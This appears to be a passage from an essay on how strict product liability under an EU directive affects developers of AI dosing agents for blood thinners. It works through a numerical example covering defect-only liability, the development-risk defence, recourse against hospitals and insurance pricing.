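Critics of strict liability worry that it makes developers pay for the harm they cause without rewarding them for the harm they prevent. Suppose a dosing agent prevents 30 strokes a year among 10,000 patients but causes 5 serious bleeds, and each injury costs €200,000. A developer liable for all 5 bleeds would owe €1 million a year, or €100 per patient. If clinics would pay only €80 per patient, the developer would withdraw the agent, and patients would suffer 25 more serious injuries a year.

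The directive makes developers pay only for defects, so it doesn't go that far. A blood thinner can cause bleeding even at the right dose. If a perfectly designed agent would still have caused 4 of the 5 bleeds, the developer would owe compensation for one, or €20 per patient, and could stay in business. The developer can also avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while it controlled the product. Member states may exclude that defence in some circumstances, and the objection is stronger where they do.

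The usual reply to the critics is that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the risk. A €50,000 test that prevented half of the injuries caused by defects would save the developer €100,000 a year in compensation, so the developer would have a reason to run it. Negligence law could create the same incentive, but only if the patient could identify the missing test and prove that a careful company would have run it. The developer of a learned agent is much more likely than the patient to know which tests would help.

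This reply is less persuasive when someone other than the developer controls the risk. If a hospital changes the format of its laboratory data without telling the developer, and a patient is injured as a result, the hospital could have prevented the injury more easily than the developer. The patient should still be able to collect compensation from the developer if the agent was defective, but the developer then needs a contract or national law that lets it recover a fair share from the hospital. Otherwise the hospital would have too little reason to be careful.

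Uncertainty is probably a bigger deterrent than the expected cost of compensation. An insurer that can't tell whether defects will cause 0.5 or 5 bleeds a year in the example faces a cost of €10 to €100 per patient, and may charge a start-up close to the higher figure. Silent testing and a gradual release could lower the premium by showing how often the agent makes dangerous mistakes, whereas weakening patients' rights would lower it by leaving injured people to bear the cost.
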